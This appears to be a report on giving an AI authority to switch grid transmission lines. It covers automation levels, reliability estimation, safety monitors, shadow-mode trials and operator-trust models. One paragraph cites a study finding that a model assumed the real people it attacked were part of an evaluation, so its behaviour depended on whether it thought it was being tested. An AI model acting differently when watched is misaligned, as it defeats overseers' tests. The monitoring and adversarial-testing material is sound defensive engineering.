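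CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers the use of AI in the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote the guidance with the National Security Agency, the FBI and security agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is advice, so it neither permits nor forbids a given level of automation. Two of the risks it lists bear on control authority. The first is drift, in which a model of the process gradually stops matching the plant. For example, a control room AI trained before a new wind farm opened might misjudge flows in the north. The second is a bypass of safety processes. For example, an AI might send commands by a route that skips the substation's interlocks, which block dangerous switching.

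### Autonomy scales for nuclear plants and railways

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines its own levels of AI and autonomy for commercial nuclear activities in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (2023), which runs to 2027. The last column gives an approximate match with the ten levels of automation.

| NRC level | What the AI does | Nearest of the ten levels |
|---|---|---|
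| 0: Not used | Nothing | 1 |
| 1: Insight | Guides or optimises work that does not affect plant safety, security or control | No single match |
| 2: Collaboration | Makes recommendations that could affect safety, security or control, which a person vets and carries out | 2–4 |
| 3: Operation | Makes decisions and conducts operations under human oversight | 6–7 |
| 4: Fully autonomous | Operates and adapts without relying on human intervention or oversight | 8–10 |

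The scale mixes two criteria, since the step from level 1 to level 2 depends on what the AI's output could affect and the later steps depend on who decides. It also has no obvious place for an AI that carries out an action after a person approves it, which is the grid company's initial choice for switching. The NRC calls the levels notional and uses them to prepare its own staff for coming applications, so the scale does not authorise operators to use AI at any of its levels.

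In the US, an older rule, section 50.54 of the NRC's regulations, allows only licensed operators to manipulate a reactor's controls. Using other equipment that could change the reactor's power requires the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls. The rule leaves room for automatic protection systems, which shut a reactor down without an operator's approval, but little room for an AI that decides for itself when to adjust power. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to overhaul its regulations, so the wording may have changed.

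Railways use grades of automation from 0 to 4. At grade 1, a driver runs the train with automatic protection against errors. At grade 2, the system starts and stops the train while a driver stays in the cab. Grade 3 has an attendant on board but no driver, and grade 4 needs no staff on board. Metros in Copenhagen and Paris run at grade 4, using conventional control systems that follow fixed rules on closed tracks. These metros show that regulators will accept very high machine authority when engineers can restrict what the machine encounters and does, but they are not evidence that a learning system deserves the same authority on an open network.

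### Grid companies still use AI for advice

TenneT's GridOptions still only recommends actions, and operators carry out every one themselves. Because the tool plans a day ahead, an operator can spend half an hour comparing two strategies for tomorrow afternoon without delaying anything, whereas a remedy for line 12 would come too late if its review took that long. Success with GridOptions would therefore provide some evidence about the quality of the AI's proposals, but almost none about whether people can review them under time pressure.

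US grid operators describe a similar role. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, presents machine learning as decision support in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). The systems it describes give operators real-time insights and recommendations to help them decide faster. PJM, which coordinates the grid across a large part of the eastern United States, reported on its own trials in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It sees enormous potential but does not expect to realise it quickly, and it lists five core needs that an organisation must address before it can successfully deploy and sustain AI. Because both papers come from the operators themselves, their caution carries more weight than a vendor's forecast would.

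A pilot in California gave an AI less authority than the headline about it suggested. *California is set to become the first US state to manage power outages with AI*, published by MIT Technology Review in July 2025, described a pilot of Genie, a generative AI product from the software company OATI. The pilot was at the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid. Genie's first job was to read and sort reports of equipment outages, which staff had been doing by hand. OATI also spoke of autonomous decisions in future. Sorting reports gives the AI no control over switches, but it can still affect the grid, because an engineer may overlook an outage that the software has misfiled.

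Nuclear operators have begun with AI uses even further removed from plant control. In November 2024 the Californian utility PG&E announced that its Diablo Canyon plant would use Neutron Enterprise, a generative AI tool from the start-up Atomic Canyon, to search the plant's large collection of technical documents. Staff read the results and do the work themselves. This looks like level 1 on the NRC's scale, as long as staff check the original document before basing a safety decision on an answer.

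### Where AI has moved from advice to action

From 2016 an AI recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres, which are a form of critical digital infrastructure, and operators applied them. The operators found that this took too much effort and supervision, so Google gave the AI direct control. According to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018), every five minutes the AI receives readings from thousands of sensors, predicts how different settings would affect energy use, and picks the best settings within safety limits. The local control system checks each instruction against its own limits before acting. The AI discards actions in which it has low confidence, and operators can return to conventional control at any time.

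Google reported average energy savings of about 30 per cent within months. The figure comes from the company that built the system, and it measures efficiency, not safety. The design is still instructive because Google accepted lower savings to narrow the range of permitted settings.

A chemical plant in Japan made a similar change. In early 2022, the control-systems company Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let a reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, operate valves on a distillation column for 35 days. Operators had been adjusting the valves by hand because conventional automatic control could not handle this part of the plant. The system trained on a simulator before it controlled the real column. The plant, by then part of ENEOS Materials, formally adopted it in 2023 after about a year of use. By the companies' own account, the system cut steam use on this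 one column by around 40 per cent compared with manual control.

In 2025, Honeywell and the petrochemical company Borouge announced a more ambitious project, a proof of concept at Borouge's complex in Ruwais, in the United Arab Emirates, which they hoped would lead to the industry's first AI-driven control room. At that point they had a plan but no operating results. Because "AI-driven" could describe anything from level 4 to level 7, a designer who wants to use Ruwais as a precedent should ask which settings the AI may change, how far, and which changes need an operator's approval.

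The cooling system and the distillation column both involve small, frequent adjustments to one process, and the effects appear soon enough for a separate controller or an operator to correct them. Switching a transmission line such as line 12, by contrast, is a single large step that changes flows across a region at once. Evidence from cooling plants therefore gives only weak support for automatic switching, but it does support starting the AI in an advisory role, limiting its range of actions and keeping an independent check.

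Under these rules, and judging by these deployments, the grid company could start by having the AI recommend remedies for line 12 and switch only after an operator approves. Letting the AI switch automatically unless an operator vetoes the action within a set period would be a much bigger step. A European company should plan for the duties that apply to high-risk AI before taking that step, and a US company should expect a review by its reliability coordinator. Either company would also have to produce its own evidence that the AI is good enough, because no transmission company described here has yet given an AI that authority.

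## Estimating how far the AI component deserves trust

Before the grid company lets the AI switch lines, it needs to know how likely the AI is to perform each function correctly, and under which conditions. A log of past cases gives an initial estimate, which live checks can raise or lower for the current case. However, some changes, such as a software update, can make the log a poor predictor of the AI's performance.

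### Deciding what counts as correct

A remedy can bring line 12 back within its rating and still be a bad one, for example if the grid could then no longer survive the loss of another line. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI that controls robots and other physical machines, therefore sorts trials into four outcomes. For line 12 they would look like this:

- **Safe success.** The remedy relieves line 12 and breaks no rule.
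- **Safe failure.** The AI finds no remedy but reports this early enough for the operator to act.
- **Unsafe success.** The remedy relieves line 12 but leaves the grid one fault away from a blackout.
- **Unsafe failure.** Line 12 stays overloaded and a second line overloads too.

Only safe successes count as correct. The company should still track safe failures, because an AI that declines every hard case does no damage but is little help during a storm.

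The count must also include proposals that operators rejected. Operators reject some of the worst ones, so counting only executed remedies would overstate the AI's reliability.

### From a log of cases to an estimate

Suppose the grid company has retrained its AI since it first expected 85 correct remedies in 100. Over the next year the new version proposed remedies for 200 overloads, and engineers judged 196 of them correct: 179 of 180 in ordinary weather and 17 of 20 in storms. (These figures are illustrative.)

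Raw fractions are unreliable when cases are few, since three correct remedies out of three would give a perfect score. A Bayesian calculation avoids this. Let p be the AI's true success rate, which nobody knows. Before looking at the log, the company treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior, or Beta(1, 1). For any given p, the probability of a log with s correct and f wrong remedies is proportional to

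p^s × (1 − p)^f.

Multiplying the prior by this expression gives an updated distribution for p, called Beta(s + 1, f + 1). Its mean is

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2).

For storms, this is 18/22, or 0.818. The same distribution gives a more cautious figure, the 5 per cent lower bound. There is a 5 per cent chance that p is below it.

| Conditions | Correct remedies | Distribution | Mean | 5% lower bound |
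|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 196 of 200 | Beta(197, 5) | 0.975 | 0.955 |
| Ordinary weather | 179 of 180 | Beta(180, 2) | 0.989 | 0.974 |
| Storms | 17 of 20 | Beta(18, 4) | 0.818 | 0.671 |

*Illustrative figures.*

The overall figure is the wrong one to use because it reflects the mix of weather in last year's log, where nine cases in ten came from ordinary days. An operator deals with one overload at a time, either in a storm or not. The overall mean implies 2.5 wrong remedies in 100, while the storm mean implies 18. Using the overall lower bound does not solve the problem, because 0.955 is still far above the storm mean. Overestimating the AI's reliability is also more dangerous during storms, which knock out lines and leave less room for a second mistake.

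The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If weather made no difference, at least three of the four wrong remedies would fall among the 20 storm cases only about 3 times in 1,000.

The company could split the storm cases again, perhaps by how many lines are out for maintenance, but the groups soon become too small. A group with four correct remedies out of four has a mean of 0.833 and a lower bound of only 0.55. Engineers should choose the groups in advance, for physical reasons, rather than search the log for a split that favours the AI.

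The calculation also assumes that cases are independent. If 12 of the 20 storm cases came from one night in January, they carry much less information than 12 separate storms would, and the true lower bound is below 0.67.

Replacing the uniform prior with the AI model's score on a public benchmark is risky because the score may not reflect performance on the task at hand. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) reports a test of a system that compares an estimate of a chatbot's trustworthiness with an estimate of the user's trust. Fifteen people used the chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks. The researchers set its initial trustworthiness at 0.925, the underlying model's score on a general-knowledge benchmark. The users' initial trust averaged 0.658, and the system classed all 15 as under-trusting before they had exchanged any messages with the chatbot. Ding and colleagues conclude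 that the estimate should start from evidence about the kind of task at hand, or stay undefined until enough has accumulated. In the storm example, giving a benchmark score of 0.925 the weight of 100 past cases would raise the mean from 0.818 to 0.91 without the AI having handled any more storms.

### Separating ignorance from known failure

A reliability estimate of 0.5 for the AI in ice storms could mean that engineers tried it in 18 of them and it failed in nine, or that nobody has tried it in an ice storm and the estimate comes entirely from the prior. Subjective logic, a form of probability calculus, distinguishes between these two cases.

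Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues (2025), in *PaTAS*, set out the basic version. An opinion about a statement, such as "the AI will choose a correct remedy", has three parts that add up to 1: belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u). With r correct and s wrong cases, they are

b = r / (r + s + W), d = s / (r + s + W), u = W / (r + s + W).

W is a positive number that sets how quickly evidence reduces uncertainty. The opinion also has a base rate (a), the probability someone would assign without any evidence. To get a single probability, the analyst calculates b + a × u. With W = 2 and a = 0.5, the result equals the mean of the Beta distribution.

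| Conditions | Correct remedies | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weather | 179 of 180 | 0.984 | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.989 |
| Storms | 17 of 20 | 0.773 | 0.136 | 0.091 | 0.818 |
| Ice storms, tested | 9 of 18 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Ice storms, untested | None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

*Illustrative figures.*

A company that looks only at the last column cannot tell whether its AI fails in half of all ice storms or is untested. An AI with that failure rate needs repair or a rule against using it in ice storms, while an untested AI needs tests.

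For a single log, subjective logic adds no information to the Beta distribution. It is more useful when evidence comes from someone else, such as the AI's supplier. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) describes discounting, which gives a report less weight the less the recipient trusts its source. Suppose the supplier reports belief of 0.90, disbelief of 0.05 and uncertainty of 0.05 about the AI's performance in ice storms, and the grid company's belief in the supplier's reports is 0.6. The company multiplies the supplier's belief and disbelief by 0.6, which gives 0.54 and 0.03. The remaining 0.43 becomes uncertainty, because doubt about the supplier is not evidence that the AI fails.

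A second operation, fusion, combines opinions from several sources. Ouattara and colleagues note that the right formula depends on whether the sources are independent. If two consultants ran the same simulator with the same storm data, their results amount to roughly one piece of evidence, so adding their cases together would understate the uncertainty.

### Live evidence about the case at hand

The figure from the log, 0.818, is the same for every storm. During operation, the company can also use the AI's own confidence, checks for unfamiliar inputs, and independent monitors.

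Many models attach a confidence figure to each output. Engineers call these figures calibrated if about 90 in 100 outputs marked "90 per cent" are correct, which is different from the calibration of an operator's trust. The grid company can check the AI's figures by grouping past proposals by stated confidence and counting how many in each group were correct. If only 41 of 50 proposals marked "95 per cent" were correct, the figures are too high. Engineers can rescale them, but a correction that works in ordinary weather may fail in storms. Ouattara and colleagues cite research showing that confidence figures become less reliable when new data differ from the training data. They also point out that rescaled figures can mislead if the inputs or training data are corrupted.

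A separate check can measure how far the current grid state is from the states in the training data. If the distance exceeds a set limit, the company stops applying the estimate from the log. Ouattara and colleagues built a more elaborate system, PaTAS, which traces a neural network's calculation and estimates how far each output rests on reliable inputs and parameters. In their experiments, it flagged outputs that were accurate but depended on parameters learned from corrupted data. However, they detected unfamiliar inputs by comparing them with the training data, so a grid company should probably start with that simpler comparison.

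An input can look familiar and still be wrong. If the data feed from three substations freezes at 16:00, the frozen readings resemble an ordinary afternoon because they were one. Catching this takes an independent monitor that checks the age of the data. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends specifying five things for each monitor, which for this one might be:

- **Assumption:** the AI is working from current readings.
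- **Signal:** the age of the newest reading from each substation, checked every 10 seconds.
- **Threshold:** 60 seconds.
- **Response and deadline:** block proposals that depend on the affected substations within 10 seconds.
- **Responsible person:** the shift supervisor, who confirms that the feed has recovered.

Another monitor could run each proposed remedy through a conventional power-flow calculation. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI makes 1,000 proposals in storms, of which 182 are wrong, and that the monitor blocks 80 per cent of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the correct ones. Then 36 wrong and 777 correct proposals reach the operator, so about 96 per cent of the proposals the operator sees are correct, compared with 82 per cent without the monitor. The company must measure the monitor's blocking rate for wrong proposals on mistakes the AI actually makes. If the monitor and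 the AI use the same faulty grid model, the monitor will approve wrong remedies that result from the model's errors.

Monitors can also fail silently, as FirstEnergy's alarm software did in 2003. A monitor should therefore send a regular signal that it is working, and the company should treat a missing signal as a fault.

Wen (2026), in *Toward Machine Risk Perception*, proposes a simple way to turn live warning signs into one figure for humanoid robots:

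trust = 1 − estimated accident probability.

"Trust" here means the robot's confidence in its own safe operation, so it is closer to a trustworthiness estimate than to operator trust. In the study's example, a robot that may fall onto a person, the accident probability is

P = (1 − e^(−1.2q)) / (1 + e^(−1.6(m − 2))),

where q is the number of recent warning signs and m is the number of different types. After a small foot slip, trust is 0.88. A sudden twist of the torso lowers it to 0.54, and a sideways shift in the centre of mass lowers it to 0.19. Below 0.3, the robot cancels its next step and braces itself.

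The rule is quick and easy to inspect, but with no warning signs q is 0, the accident probability is 0 and trust is 1. A robot with dead sensors would therefore get a trust score of 1, as would FirstEnergy's alarm system after it went silent. The rule treats missing evidence as evidence of safety, an error that subjective logic prevents. Wen set the parameters using recorded accident patterns and sensitivity tests, but tested the rule only in simulation and does not present it as ready for use. A control room could add up warning signs in the same way, provided that a missing signal increases uncertainty.

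### Why a track record may not carry over

The AI's reliability is hardest to estimate for rare events. To be 95 per cent sure that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 storm cases, the company would need about 3,000 such cases without a failure. At 20 cases a year, that would take 150 years. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that a record without accidents may reflect light use, cautious operators or luck. The company therefore needs other kinds of evidence too, each with its own limits. A mathematical proof can show that no permitted switching sequence cuts off a town, but only if the grid model in the proof matches the real grid. A simulator can run a thousand ice storms overnight, but if its model of ice on power lines is wrong, all the results may be wrong.

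Drift, such as the change in flows after a new wind farm opens, makes old cases less relevant even if the software stays the same. The company can check for it by comparing recent results with the estimate. If the estimated success rate is 0.989, 30 ordinary cases should contain about 0.3 wrong remedies, so three would be a strong warning.

Software updates can suddenly change how reliable the AI is. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists retraining, new sensors and controller updates among the changes that can invalidate earlier evidence without any visible failure. It also warns against releasing an update merely because its average benchmark score is higher. The company can replay the 200 logged cases through the new version to find remedies that used to be correct and no longer are. If the developers trained the new version on those cases, its successes should not count as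 fresh evidence.

The Beta calculation assumes that future cases resemble past ones, an assumption that fails when an attacker chooses the case. Someone who can forge meter readings needs only one pattern that produces a wrong remedy, and can then use it repeatedly. A record of 179 correct remedies out of 180 does not rule out such a pattern, so the company needs separate tests in which specialists try to deceive the AI.

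With general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, success on hard tasks does not guarantee reliability on easy ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. When they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, their average fell to 86 per cent. The researchers had selected questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these results do not show how often models make mistakes in everyday work. Individual people answered about 91 per cent of the original questions correctly.

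The drop still matters for a control room because small error rates add up: at 0.989 per remedy, the chance of 100 correct remedies in a row is only about one in three. Across the models that Kelly and colleagues tested, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got right on some tries and wrong on others. Engineers cannot detect this from a log with one try per case, so if the grid company's AI uses a language model, they should run each logged case several times, renaming the substations and reordering the lines. They should also supply line flows as numbers, because errors in reading images made up 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Operators cannot count on the model to sound unsure when it is wrong. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39 per cent of the failed cases examined, Google's in 14 per cent and OpenAI's in 7 per cent.

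*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that an Anthropic model often reasoned that the real people it was attacking were simulated as part of its evaluation. A model's conduct in a test may therefore depend on whether it believes the situation is real.

### Running the AI in parallel without authority

The company can run the AI in parallel, which engineers often call shadow mode, to gather evidence under real conditions without risking the grid. The AI receives the control room's live data and produces proposals, but operators do not see them and no command can reach a switch. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends increasing realism and possible harm in stages, and moving on only when the evidence still holds at the new stage. A parallel run would fit between simulation and a limited trial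 with real authority.

For line 12, the company would first freeze the software version and define a correct remedy. The AI would then record each remedy it proposed and when it would have switched, while operators handled the overload as usual. Afterwards, engineers would load the recorded grid state into a simulator and grade the AI's remedy and the operator's without knowing which was which. The grades would also give the company a success rate for its operators under the same conditions.

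A parallel run exposes the AI to frozen feeds, odd maintenance plans and actual time pressure, which simulation designers may leave out. But the results still depend partly on a simulator, because nobody carries out the AI's remedy. The grid responds to the operator's actions instead, so the run cannot show how the AI would cope with the consequences of its own earlier switching. It also doesn't test the AI's link to the switches or show how operators would treat its proposals.

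Storm evidence would accumulate slowly. If the AI got 78 of the next 80 storm cases right, its storm record would be 95 out of 100, with a mean of 0.94 and a lower bound of about 0.90. At 20 cases a year, those 80 cases would take four years to collect, and the company would probably want to update the software before then. The company could gather evidence faster by replaying archived storms that the developers had never used for training.

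### Graded levels of trustworthiness

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* grades the whole case for trusting a system, from T0 to T5, because a high success rate cannot make up for a missing stop button. These levels measure how much trust the evidence supports, whereas the ten levels of automation describe how much the machine may do. The right-hand column shows how the T levels apply to the grid.

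| Level | What the evidence supports | Possible equivalent for line 12 |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | No trustworthiness claim | A supplier demonstrates a few chosen cases |
| T1 | Narrow, predefined actions within physical limits, under constant supervision | The AI runs one approved switching sequence while the operator watches |
| T2 | Selected skills, with live monitoring and a person ready to take over | The AI chooses among several approved remedies |
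| T3 | A complete task within tested conditions, with a timely request for help outside them | The AI handles overloads in ordinary weather and calls the operator before a storm |
| T4 | Several tasks, including foreseeable failures, without an immediate human response | The AI also copes with a lost data feed or a stuck switch |
| T5 | Trustworthiness maintained as models, tasks and conditions change | The company reviews the evidence after every update and new line |

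Assessors set the AI's trust level by considering its capability, safety and engineering, the evidence, and how the company governs its use. The level cannot be higher than the weakest safety-critical area supports. For example, an AI that got 179 of 180 remedies right but had no live monitoring could not rise above T1, because T2 requires monitoring. The same AI can also have different trust levels in ordinary weather and in storms.

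The survey leaves numerical thresholds to each industry, so two assessors could reasonably give the line 12 AI different levels. The scale is most useful for finding the weakest part of the case. The company still needs the storm estimate and its lower bound to compare the expected costs of letting the AI act and letting the operator act, or to change the AI's authority during a storm.

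## Measuring and modelling the operator's trust

The line 12 AI has an estimated trustworthiness of 0.818 in storms. The grid company still has to find out whether its operators expect 60 correct remedies in 100, or 99. Operator trust is an attitude, so researchers cannot measure it directly. They infer it from what people report, what they do and how their bodies react, and use equations to track how it changes from one case to the next.

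### Five ways to measure trust

| Measure | Use in the control room | What else could produce the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Operators rate the AI at the end of a shift | Tact, mood, or a personal way of using the scale |
| Report of change | Operators press "up", "same" or "down" after each proposal | Relief or annoyance at how the case turned out |
| Reliance and overrides | The software logs what operators accept and reject | Time pressure, or knowledge that the AI lacks |
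| Checking | The software logs how often operators open the power-flow display | Workload, or a rule that requires checks |
| Physiological signals | Sensors record heart rate, skin conductance or brain activity | Stress, effort or movement |

*Illustrative examples.*

Questionnaires come closest to the definition of trust because they ask about the attitude itself, but people use rating scales differently. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, asked people in a driving simulator to rate their trust from 0 to 100. They point out that a rating means little unless we know the level at which that person starts to use the automation. For example, an operator who reports 60 but uses the AI only above 70 will work by hand, while a colleague who reports 50 and uses it above 40 will let the AI act.

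Long questionnaires also interrupt the work. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, therefore gave a 14-question scale only before each session. During the session, people reported whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same, and each rise or fall moved the recorded figure by 5 percentage points. The simulation paused if 45 seconds passed without a report, but a live grid can't be paused. Errors in the recorded figure can also accumulate. If an operator's trust changes by only 2 points each time, ten reports in the same direction put the figure 30 points out.

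Logs of operators' reliance on an AI are easy to collect and don't interrupt their work. But *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a critical review, warns against equating trust with accepting what an AI produces. An operator who had already picked the same switch can accept the AI's proposal without trusting the AI. Another operator may reject the proposal because they know a repair crew is at the substation, and still trust the AI as much as before.

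How often operators check automation is a similarly imperfect measure of their trust. They tend to check less when they trust it more, but they also check less when they are busy with several alarms.

Physiological signals can be recorded without asking the operator questions. *TIP* (2023) mentions a method that classifies people as trusting or distrusting from brain activity and skin conductance. Ding and colleagues caution that heart rate reflects stress but not necessarily trust. Storms make this problem worse because they both put operators under stress and make the AI less reliable. A classifier trained on data from storms might detect stress from the storm rather than distrust of the AI.

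The grid company could ask operators at the end of each shift how many cases in 100 they expect the AI to get right in each function, and log their overrides and checks during the shift. Managers should not see individual answers, because operators would then give tactful answers rather than honest ones.

### The pasteurisation plant experiments

Some of the most influential experiments on trust in process control used a simulated pasteurisation plant, which had to heat raw milk enough to kill bacteria without spoiling it. Operators supervised the plant and could run parts of it by hand or leave them to automatic controllers.

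*Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two experiments in which operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence significantly reduced their trust, even if it did not affect the performance of the whole system. If the same holds in a control room, an AI that gives the wrong name for a substation could lose operators' trust even though its remedy works.

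Operators used automation when they trusted it and preferred manual control when they distrusted it. They monitored it less when they trusted it more. Distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component.

John D. Lee, who later wrote the 2004 review with See, added operators' self-confidence to the research on trust. His dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), describes four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Moray supervised it, and the two published an article under the same title in 1994.

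In the first experiment, trust changed with a delay. The effects of a fault spread over several trials, whether the fault was brief or continuous. Lee and Moray expressed this pattern as a "trust transfer function", an equation that converts a history of events into a level of trust. According to *Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop* (2018), their model uses earlier trust, the machine's performance and faults. A simplified version is

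T(k + 1) = a × T(k) + b × P(k) − c × F(k),

where T is trust, P is performance, F is the size of a fault and k counts the trials. The term with a carries old trust forward, so a fault still matters after engineers have repaired it. If a is 0.6 and a fault lowers trust by 0.20, then 0.12 of the loss remains one trial later and 0.07 after two. (These figures are illustrative.)

The second experiment examined when operators chose automatic control. Their choices corresponded to a combination of their trust in the automation and their confidence in controlling the system manually. For example, an operator who trusts the AI at 0.70 might let it do the switching if their confidence in switching by hand is 0.50, but not if it is 0.90. Lee's time-series model, which included trust, self-confidence and individual biases, accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variance in the use of the three automatic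 controllers.

Trust and self-confidence do not fully explain this strong result. The third experiment linked the individual biases to operators' general attitudes towards automation, which exist before any experience with a particular controller. The model was also autoregressive, using earlier values to predict later ones, so part of the fit may come from operators continuing what they were already doing. Still, the third experiment showed that the model also described operators' choices under different faults. In the fourth, operators monitored automation more often when they distrusted it, and certain patterns of monitoring were associated with poor performance.

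Patton and Wickens found a low average correlation between trust and dependence. This is consistent with Lee's result because Patton and Wickens compared different people, whereas Lee followed operators over time and took their self-confidence into account. In a control room, a drop in one operator's trust can therefore be more informative than a difference between two operators' ratings.

A later study contradicted Muir and Moray's finding about what best predicts trust. Muir distinguished three beliefs about a machine: that it behaves consistently (predictability), that the operator can count on it (dependability), and that it will cope with situations nobody has yet seen (faith). Muir and Moray found that faith best predicted trust at first, then dependability, and finally predictability. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, followed the same procedure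 with undergraduates and found that dependability was the best predictor throughout. Their participants also used automatic control more than manual control, unlike Muir and Moray's.

Jieun Lee (2020), the lead researcher on the replication, had reached the same conclusion in a doctoral thesis, *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. Lee repeated the pasteurisation task with 12 male students and later with engineering students, and also tested drivers of partly automated vehicles. Trust that fell after a fault could recover when people saw the machine work without errors.

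With a dozen participants and three ratings that are probably correlated, a study could easily get the order of importance wrong by chance. The studies were also done at different times, and people used the automation differently in each. Neither order is a sound basis for a training programme. The replication favours showing new operators the AI's record over asking them to take the AI on faith, which would be sensible anyway.

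### A simple rule for updating trust

A linear model predicts the next level of trust by adding up fixed multiples of the current level and the latest performance. It treats good and bad performance symmetrically. If failures affect trust more than successes do, the model needs a separate equation for each case and switches between them. Suppose trust runs from 0 to 1, gains 5 per cent of the remaining gap after a success and loses 30 per cent of its value after a failure:

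- After a success: T(k + 1) = T(k) + 0.05 × (1 − T(k))
- After a failure: T(k + 1) = 0.70 × T(k)

An operator starts at 0.60, so the gap is 0.40. Each success leaves 95 per cent of the gap, and after ten successes it has shrunk to 0.24 and trust has risen to 0.76. One failure then cuts trust to 0.53. The operator needs fourteen more successes to regain the earlier level, since thirteen fall just short. One failure has cancelled more than ten successes. (All these figures are illustrative.)

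The order of events also matters. If the failure comes before the ten successes, trust falls from 0.60 to 0.42 and then climbs to 0.65, compared with 0.53 when the failure comes last.

In the long run, the rule produces badly calibrated trust. If the AI succeeds with probability p, average trust settles at

0.05p / (0.05p + 0.30 × (1 − p)).

This gives an average trust of 0.94 in ordinary weather, where the estimate is 0.989, but only 0.43 in storms, where the estimate is 0.818. An operator who saw only storms would trust the AI far too little, even without ignoring any evidence. Average trust equals the success rate only if the two percentages in the rule are the same. A failure may do far more harm than a success does good, which is a reason to be careful about relying on the AI, but it does not change how often the AI is right.

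Some assumptions can push trust the other way. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, Kalluri (2026) simulated workers who lost more trust from a failure than they gained from a success. Overall, trust still did not fall faster than it grew, because the simulation included ways of repairing it. In the scenario with an unreliable robot, trust reached 73.2, the highest of any scenario, although the robot's success rate was only 33.4 per cent. No people took part, so these results describe the equations rather than operators. They are a reason not to choose the percentages simply because they look plausible.

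### Three patterns among 51 supervisors

Williams and colleagues fitted such percentages to data from real people. Their 51 unpaid participants supervised a group of simulated robots that searched a 50 km by 50 km area for 30 survivors. Participants set how widely the robots spread out. A narrow formation detected survivors more reliably but moved more slowly, and the robots had limited fuel. Participants also solved subtraction problems in a chat box, to keep them occupied when the search needed little attention. After a one-minute practice, each participant completed two full sessions. The researchers used the first to fit the model and the second to test it.

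For most of the range of trust, the model has the form

T(k + 1) = A × T(k) + B × P(k) + G.

Here A is the share of current trust that carries over to the next step, B is the effect of performance, and G is a constant term. Performance, P, is the recent rate of finding survivors minus the average rate since the start, so it is positive when the robots are doing better than their average. A, B and G take one set of values when P is negative and another when it is zero or positive. Four more sets keep trust within 0 and 100 per cent when it is close to either limit, making six modes in all.

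Remembering one more past value of trust made little difference to the predictions for any participant. Williams and colleagues then grouped people by their two values of A:

| Cluster | Share of participants | A when performance is worse than before | A when performance is the same or better | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 59.2% | 0.998 | 0.997 | Nearly the same in both cases |
| Pessimistic | 32.6% | 0.988 | 0.997 | Quick to lose trust, slow to gain it |
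| Optimistic | About 8% | 0.996 | 0.971 | Quick to gain trust, slow to lose it |

The small differences build up because the equation runs again at every step. The influence of old trust halves in about 57 steps at 0.988 and in about 230 steps at 0.997.

Even in the ambivalent group, a drop in performance changed trust almost three times as much as an equal rise, with B at 24.2 when performance was worse than before and 8.88 otherwise. A linear equation with one value of B for both directions would not capture this difference.

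The clusters are not firmly established. The percentages fit 29, 16 and 4 people out of 49, so the optimistic cluster probably contains only four people, and two participants seem to be missing from the count. The researchers chose three clusters because using more produced some with only one member. In the pessimistic cluster, B is negative in both cases, which taken literally means that better performance lowers trust. That could be a real effect in this group, but the equation may be fitting noise or a slow drift in mood.

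Each cluster's model had a smaller maximum error on data from the second session than a single model for everyone. The models for the pessimistic and optimistic clusters also had a smaller maximum error than models fitted to each individual. Williams and colleagues explain that people reacted differently in the two sessions, so individual models were fitted to peculiarities of the first session that did not recur. Part of a small cluster's advantage may also come from its size, because it is less likely to include someone very hard to predict. For a control room with 20 operators, these results support starting with a few group models and fitting individual ones only after many shifts.

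### Bayesian models

Bayesian models represent trust as a probability distribution and revise it as evidence arrives. One type assumes that operators themselves count evidence, much as the grid company did when it turned its log into a trustworthiness estimate. *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes such a model by Guo and Yang, in which a person's positive and negative experiences set the two parameters of a Beta distribution. Average trust is

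α / (α + β),

where each success adds to α and each failure adds to β. Unlike the calculation for the AI's record, the model can give failures a larger weight.

An operator who starts with α = 6 and β = 4 has a trust of 0.60. If each success adds 1 to α and each failure adds 6 to β, ten successes and one failure bring trust to 16 / 26, or 0.62, whatever their order. The linear rule gave 0.53 or 0.65, depending on when the failure came.

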